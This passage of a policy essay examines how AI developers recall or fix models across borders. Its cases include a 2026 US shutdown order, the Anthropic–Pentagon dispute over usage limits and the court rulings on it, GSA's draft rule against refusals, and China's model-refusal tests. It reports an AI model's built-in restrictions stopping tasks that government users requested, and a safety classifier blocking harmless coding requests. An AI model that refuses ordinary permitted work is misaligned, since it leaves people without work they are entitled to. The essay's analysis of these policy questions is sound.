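The last column shows that applying such an order to local copies could have left a French partner's flawed copy running while blocking the repair. The licence requirement applies to new transfers, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to send the partner repaired weights. A separate classifier might have fallen outside the order, which named only the two models, but lawyers would have had to settle that while the flaw remained unfixed.

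Anthropic could not have switched off US copies on classified networks, but the government could have decided for itself whether to keep using them and who could have access.

The government's legal power also doesn't match its practical power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that handing over a model's weights probably counts as releasing technology, which export law covers. Answering a prompt is much harder to argue as a release, because the user never sees the weights. Mayer Brown points to three Commerce Department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls.

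The US government has its clearest legal authority before a copy of a model leaves the country, when it can refuse an export licence. Once the copy is on a foreign partner's machines, the government may still have legal claims but cannot switch the model off. If the partner only has remote access, the government's legal authority is doubtful, but shutting off the model is easy. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, which could put published open weights beyond both legal control and remote shutdown.

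### Reactions abroad

Politicians outside the United States mostly described the shutdown as a warning about dependence. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls the infrastructure can unplug it. British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too much on American providers.

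In Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026), Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, said people had always known about this dependence "but never really felt" it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) demanded an immediate summit on sovereignty in European AI.

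The shutdown strengthened a policy that the EU had already begun. On June 3, nine days before the order, the European Commission published a package of measures on cloud computing, AI, chips and open technology. After the order, it said that such restrictions must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

The proposed remedies would affect safety recalls very differently. Some European experts want large joint investments in European models. Others think Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Fortune describes a third idea, in which the EU would pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Contracts could make an unfair shutdown less likely while leaving the developer able to withdraw a dangerous model. Pooled computers wouldn't help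 much if they ran an American model that its developer could still switch off.

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that security teams and essential services must have alternatives, because Washington can restrict access on its own. This is a stronger argument than a general wish for national models, because a hospital under attack can't wait 18 days for its usual model to return.

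HTEC replies that a European model would be just as exposed to an order from Brussels. A German company may trust Brussels more than Washington and have more influence there, so moving to a European model could still be worthwhile. But a company that wants protection from every government needs a copy that nobody else can shut down, or several models it can switch between.

Most of this evidence comes from statements by politicians, researchers and lobby groups in the first days. It shows strong political demand for independence, but not how many customers moved to local models because of the shutdown.

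### The recall dilemma

If no foreign order can stop a copy of a model, no foreign developer can recall it for safety either. Suppose Anthropic discovered that a model was reliably helping people make a biological weapon. It would stop its central service the same way it did on June 12. But if a government abroad held the weights on its own machines, Anthropic could only ask that government to stop running the model.

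A government asked to withdraw a model it hosts might agree at once, or it might hesitate because it is relying on the model during a crisis or suspects that the warning is a pretext. Someone could also have copied the weights already. A recall is still possible under local control, since local staff can shut down their own copy quickly, but a worldwide recall depends on the slowest or most distrustful holder.

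The June order also supports the worry that governments can misuse a recall power. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the security concern. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export bureau, later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law didn't require it, according to S&P Global (2026). The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, although Sacks denied that the order was connected to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

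A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) also questioned what this new use of export powers would mean for other AI companies. A foreign government could reasonably want better safeguards before it lets a similar order switch off its hospitals' software, although neither the lawsuit nor the letter proves that officials acted in bad faith.

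Misuse could also make later recalls harder. Nolan reports a warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the order might discourage AI companies from being open with the government. A developer that expects a minor jailbreak to lead to a worldwide ban has a reason to describe the jailbreak as vaguely as possible.

Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. However, it objected to "recalling" a model over a narrow jailbreak.

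A rough calculation shows why countries might choose too little recall. Suppose a model has a 5% chance each year of turning out to be dangerous enough to withdraw, and recalling one country's copy would prevent 200 units of harm. Suppose also that the country faces a 10% chance of an unjustified foreign shutdown, which would cause it 40 units of harm. The average harm is 4 units if the country accepts the recall power (0.10 × 40) and 10 if it does not (0.05 × 200), so the power is worth having for the world as a whole.

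But much of the harm from a dangerous model may fall on other countries. If only a quarter of it fell on the country that holds the copy, that country would compare 4 units with 2.5 and choose the copy nobody can recall. That choice would make sense for the country but leave everyone else worse off.

A tested substitute could change the choice by reducing the damage from an unjustified shutdown. If it cut that damage from 40 units to 20, the country would expect to lose 2 units by accepting the recall power, compared with 2.5 by refusing it. Legal limits that halved the chance of an unjustified order would have the same effect.

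## Resolving conflicts between local rules and a developer's safety policy

A customer that turns down a safety measure often gives the law as its reason, and so does a developer that insists on one. Three questions, asked in order, help to check this:

1. Does a law forbid the measure? If so, the developer has to find another measure, obtain an exemption or stop offering the service there.
2. Does a law let the customer refuse the measure? If so, the developer has to persuade the customer or offer an alternative.
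3. Does only a contract or a company's own policy stand in the way? If so, the people who wrote it can change it.

Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store payment data only in India. A developer's 30-day log containing Indian payment records would break that rule if it were stored in the United States, but not if it were stored in Mumbai. The rule also doesn't stop the developer from sending a new classifier to India. A payment company would therefore be mostly wrong to tell its supplier that Indian law forbids the supplier's monitoring.

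European law requires a supplier to get the customer's authorisation before it brings in another data processor, so the customer can refuse. Even a customer that gave general permission may object to a particular company. A German insurer could therefore block a filter that sends prompts to an outside screening firm. Another insurer could accept the same filter, because the law doesn't forbid it.

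The multinational that insisted on London cited no law, so its own compliance team could have relaxed the rule. A developer can usually find out whether a rule comes from law, a contract or company policy by asking for the section of the statute or the page of the contract.

### The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War is the hardest documented case, because the customer could also use the law against its supplier. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy for the Department was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

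That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording in every Department AI contract. At a meeting on February 24 he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 pm on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

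Until then, this was an ordinary contract dispute. No law forbade the two limits or entitled the Department to a model without them. If the government had successfully used the Defense Production Act, the limits would have become unlawful. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive complained that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. He rejected the demand and offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

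On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

The government's best argument is about democratic authority. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a military with several AI suppliers could face a different set of private rules from each. Lawfare, a legal news site, describes a related fear that undisclosed guardrails could build a company's private moral views into military tools and endanger people. Under Secretary Emil Michael also had a practical objection. By his account, Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but the Department would have had to call the company for permission in real time, which would clearly be unworkable during an attack.

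Amodei defended Anthropic's limit on weapons by arguing that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to defence, and said the Department had not accepted his offer of joint research on reliability. He defended the limit on surveillance as a matter of rights. US agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that the law had not caught up with this.

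The reliability argument is the stronger basis for a developer's safety policy, because the company that trained a model usually knows its faults better than the buyer does. The surveillance argument depends on what the law ought to be, and an AI company has no special authority on that. But a supplier doesn't need such authority to decline work, and nobody disputed that the Department could choose another supplier.

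The two sides may have disagreed less about the uses than about who should decide them. In February Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said the Department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If that was accurate, Anthropic's limits would hardly have burdened the Department, but they would also have prevented little.

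### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts heard the case. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked both the president's government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

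On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. It noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested, and it left the president and the secretary to balance the risks. It also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, finding that the Department had acted over a contract term rather than the company's support for AI regulation.

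Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Unlike a saboteur, who hides what a product will do, Anthropic had put its limits in writing. This distinction matters to any developer with a safety policy, because a supplier that can be excluded for stating a limit openly has a reason to state fewer. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

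Both sides also relied on the unpredictability of AI. Amodei gave it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that it could justify the Department's concern, and Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government reported. But every supplier's model is unpredictable, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models.

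By November 20 the full appeals court still hadn't decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and those of its contractors, while Judge Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider bans.

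Excluding a supplier also creates a safety problem, because people still depend on its model during the months it takes to remove it. In that time, the supplier has little reason to improve the model, and the customer has little reason to test a new version it will soon delete.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Department on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and obtained limits of its own.

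| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where the law allows it | No intentional surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | No independent control of weapons where law or Department policy requires human control |
| Other decisions | No further limit | No high-stakes decisions that need human approval under the same rules |
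| Enforcement | Contract | Contract, cloud-only hosting and classifiers that OpenAI runs |

The surveillance terms are fairly close. OpenAI added the wording on purchased data on March 2, four days after Amodei had used purchased data as his main example. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for argument about surveillance that happens as a by-product.

The weapons terms differ more. Anthropic's limit would have applied whatever the law allowed, while OpenAI's depends on what law and policy require. OpenAI says its contract refers to these rules as they exist today, so a later change wouldn't loosen it. In the passage it published, however, the date is attached to a directive on testing weapons, and the sentence about human control is undated. OpenAI also relies on its cloud-only hosting to rule out fully autonomous weapons, but a drone with a good data link could in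 principle take instructions from the cloud.

The Department seems to have accepted limits more easily when the contract tied them to existing law instead of a company's policy. Anthropic may have been near a similar compromise. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here."

### A draft rule against refusals

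The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, tried to settle the same question for civilian contracts. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have barred an AI system from refusing a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but wouldn't have required the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights.

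That exception could have given developers a reason to put safety fixes into the model's weights, which take longest to change. A refusal that the model learned in training could stay, but a refusal by a separate classifier might have breached the contract. No law required the classifier that Anthropic built for Fable 5 in June, and it blocked some harmless coding requests, so an agency could have called it discretionary.

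GSA revised the draft in June after industry objections. The new version dropped a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" and limited use to the work described in each contract, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA then issued a clause ahead of formal rulemaking, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The clause takes effect on October 19, according to Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026). A supplier should check how the final wording treats refusals before adding a filter for a federal customer.

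### National versions of commercial models

Some governments want a commercial model to behave differently in their country. OpenAI for Countries offers adapted versions of ChatGPT as well as help with local data centres.

OpenAI sets out its limits in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The late-2025 version let national editions change the language, style and local knowledge, but barred them from helping with persecution, mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction, and barred anyone from using them to manipulate people or weaken their participation in civic life. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI also promised that localization would not override its more important rules, except to comply with the law, and that the company would be open about significant changes made for legal reasons.

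The outcome of a government's request may therefore depend on whether a law supports it, and a government can create such a law whenever it likes. Suppose officials ask for a chatbot that never criticises the head of state. OpenAI's rules give it good grounds to refuse if this is only a preference. But if such criticism is a crime in that country, the exception for legal compliance might apply, and OpenAI would have to weigh it against its promise not to weaken civic life.

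The known cases range from harmless to uncertain. OpenAI has piloted a version for Estonian students that takes account of the local curriculum. In February 2026, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, on a version for the United Arab Emirates that would use the local dialect and might restrict some content. The report doesn't establish that OpenAI built those restrictions.

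Democracies write content rules too. GSA's March draft required suppliers to make commercial efforts to keep AI systems free of "ideological dogmas" and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. The June revision removed that example. The March draft would also have made suppliers disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with rules other than the US federal government's, which could have included the EU's AI Act.

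How a national version is adapted largely determines whether it gets fixes on time. If the developer adds local instructions and documents to the ordinary model, the developer can replace the underlying weights and retest. If someone retrains the model, as with the Thai and Nordic versions of Llama, each fix needs separate work.

### China's rules and the American bans

In China, the conflict has led to separate models. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow it. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

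An official technical document from 2024 turned this into a test with at least 500 questions that a company's model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group. It may refuse no more than 5% of the second, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything political.

These rules allow ordinary safety fixes. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report it. Companies generally have ten working days after a change to update their registered details, so registration alone shouldn't delay an urgent filter. The conflict for an American developer is over political content and state supervision.

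American developers also restrict access from China. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by groups based in China or other unsupported countries. Amodei puts the cost of cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party at several hundred million dollars in revenue. Because these are company policies, Claude would remain unavailable in China even if Beijing dropped its registration requirement.

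International products therefore need a different model for China. Apple connected iPhones outside China to ChatGPT, but Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple would use his company's AI for phones in China. The same jailbreak might work on both companies' models, but a fix from OpenAI would not repair Alibaba's.

Chinese open-weight models also follow Chinese rules when people run them abroad. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. DeepSeek published an improved R1 three months later. Anyone who wanted both the improvement and Perplexity's changes would have had to repeat the retraining on the new model.

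### Ways out and their costs

When a law forbids a safety measure, a developer can comply by building a regional variant, which leaves the product unchanged for everyone else. The developer must then maintain the variant for as long as it is in use. If the developer issues 24 fixes a year and needs ten staff-days to adapt and test each one for the variant, the work takes 240 staff-days a year, roughly the time of one full-time engineer. Ten variants would need about ten engineers, and users of the least important variant would probably wait longest for fixes.

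An exemption, such as Anthropic's looser policy for the Department, takes less work because it needs no new model. But other customers may ask for the same terms, and somebody has to apply the exemption to the right copy, as the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed. Exemptions should also have an end date so they don't outlast the reason for them.

Customer-held controls, such as logs that a bank keeps and checks itself, work well where the customer has a right to refuse. But the bank has to pay for the staff to do this, and the developer has to trust the bank.

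An outside tester can help when neither side trusts the other, for instance by running the developer's attack prompts at a ministry. But secrecy can make such checks useless for repairs. GSA's March draft let the government use its own benchmarks to test a supplier's live system at any time, without having to reveal the questions or methods, so a supplier could have learned that its model had failed without learning what to fix. The June revision improved on one point by requiring the government to explain a finding that a model broke the neutrality rules.

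A developer can keep its policy intact by leaving the market, but this can be very expensive. In the California case, Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that restoring the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

A developer that leaves rather than compromise on its safeguards doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts at misuse. The developer's full safeguards would stop 950, a weaker version that the customer would accept would stop 900, and the substitute the customer would otherwise buy would stop 700. If the developer leaves, 300 attempts succeed instead of 100. Leaving is still the better choice if the developer's model could do far more damage than the substitute, or if one concession would lead many other customers to demand the same.

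### Contract terms that keep updates flowing

Most of these disputes are easier to settle before anyone needs an urgent fix. The table lists five useful terms and shows which ones companies and governments already use.

| Term | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for critical fixes | The customer installs the fix within 7 days or switches off the affected feature | Proposal |
| End date for each version | Retirement 18 months after launch | In use, in Microsoft's standard schedule |
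| Right to test first | 30 days with both models for a major version, 15 for a minor one | 30-day overlap in use in Azure Government; both periods proposed in GSA's March draft |
| Duty to report | 72 hours for a security incident; 7 days for a change that weakens safeguards | Proposed in GSA's March draft |
| Agreed conditions for refusal | A list of excluded uses, with a right to end the contract | In use, in OpenAI's agreement with the Department |

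The most important missing term is a deadline for critical fixes, which neither OpenAI's published passage nor GSA's draft includes. In the earlier example, the slowest 10% of use raised the average exposure to 6.0 days. If those sites had to install the fix or switch off the feature within 7 days, the average would fall to at most 0.7 days (0.10 × 7).

This deadline can conflict with the right to test. Under GSA's draft, a supplier had to make a "reasonable effort" to give the government 30 days with a new major version before withdrawing the old one. An emergency withdrawal would not allow those 30 days, and lawyers could argue for weeks about what was reasonable. A contract should state explicitly that critical fixes get a shorter test, perhaps five of the seven days.

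The parties also have to agree on who decides that a fix is critical. If one side decides alone, the developer could rush through changes the customer doesn't want, or the customer could decide that nothing is critical. They could use a shared severity scale and name an outside tester to settle disagreements within two days. The customer would keep the affected feature off during that time.

Conditions for refusal should name specific uses and cover doubtful cases in advance. The Department feared that a model might stop during an operation. A contract could let the developer withhold the next version if the customer breaks the terms, but not interrupt a version already in use. Anthropic would have lost no control under such a contract on classified networks, where it couldn't stop a running copy anyway. A developer that controls the service would give up some power to stop misuse, so the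 contract would need an exception for the most serious cases.

The developer should keep delivering critical fixes during a dispute and until the customer has removed the last copy, and a single sentence in the contract could cover this. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and Amodei had promised to keep the models available for as long as necessary. In those public statements, neither man mentioned safety fixes for that period.

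Contracts have to place all these duties on the companies that do the work. GSA's March draft made the main contractor responsible for its AI supplier's compliance. The June revision replaced this with separate clauses for the company that develops the model, the one that runs it, the one that adapts it and the one that delivers the finished service. A French ministry that buys a chatbot from a local firm needs the same obligations on each company involved. If only the local firm has promised a fix within seven days, the developer and the cloud company have no obligation to help it meet that deadline.
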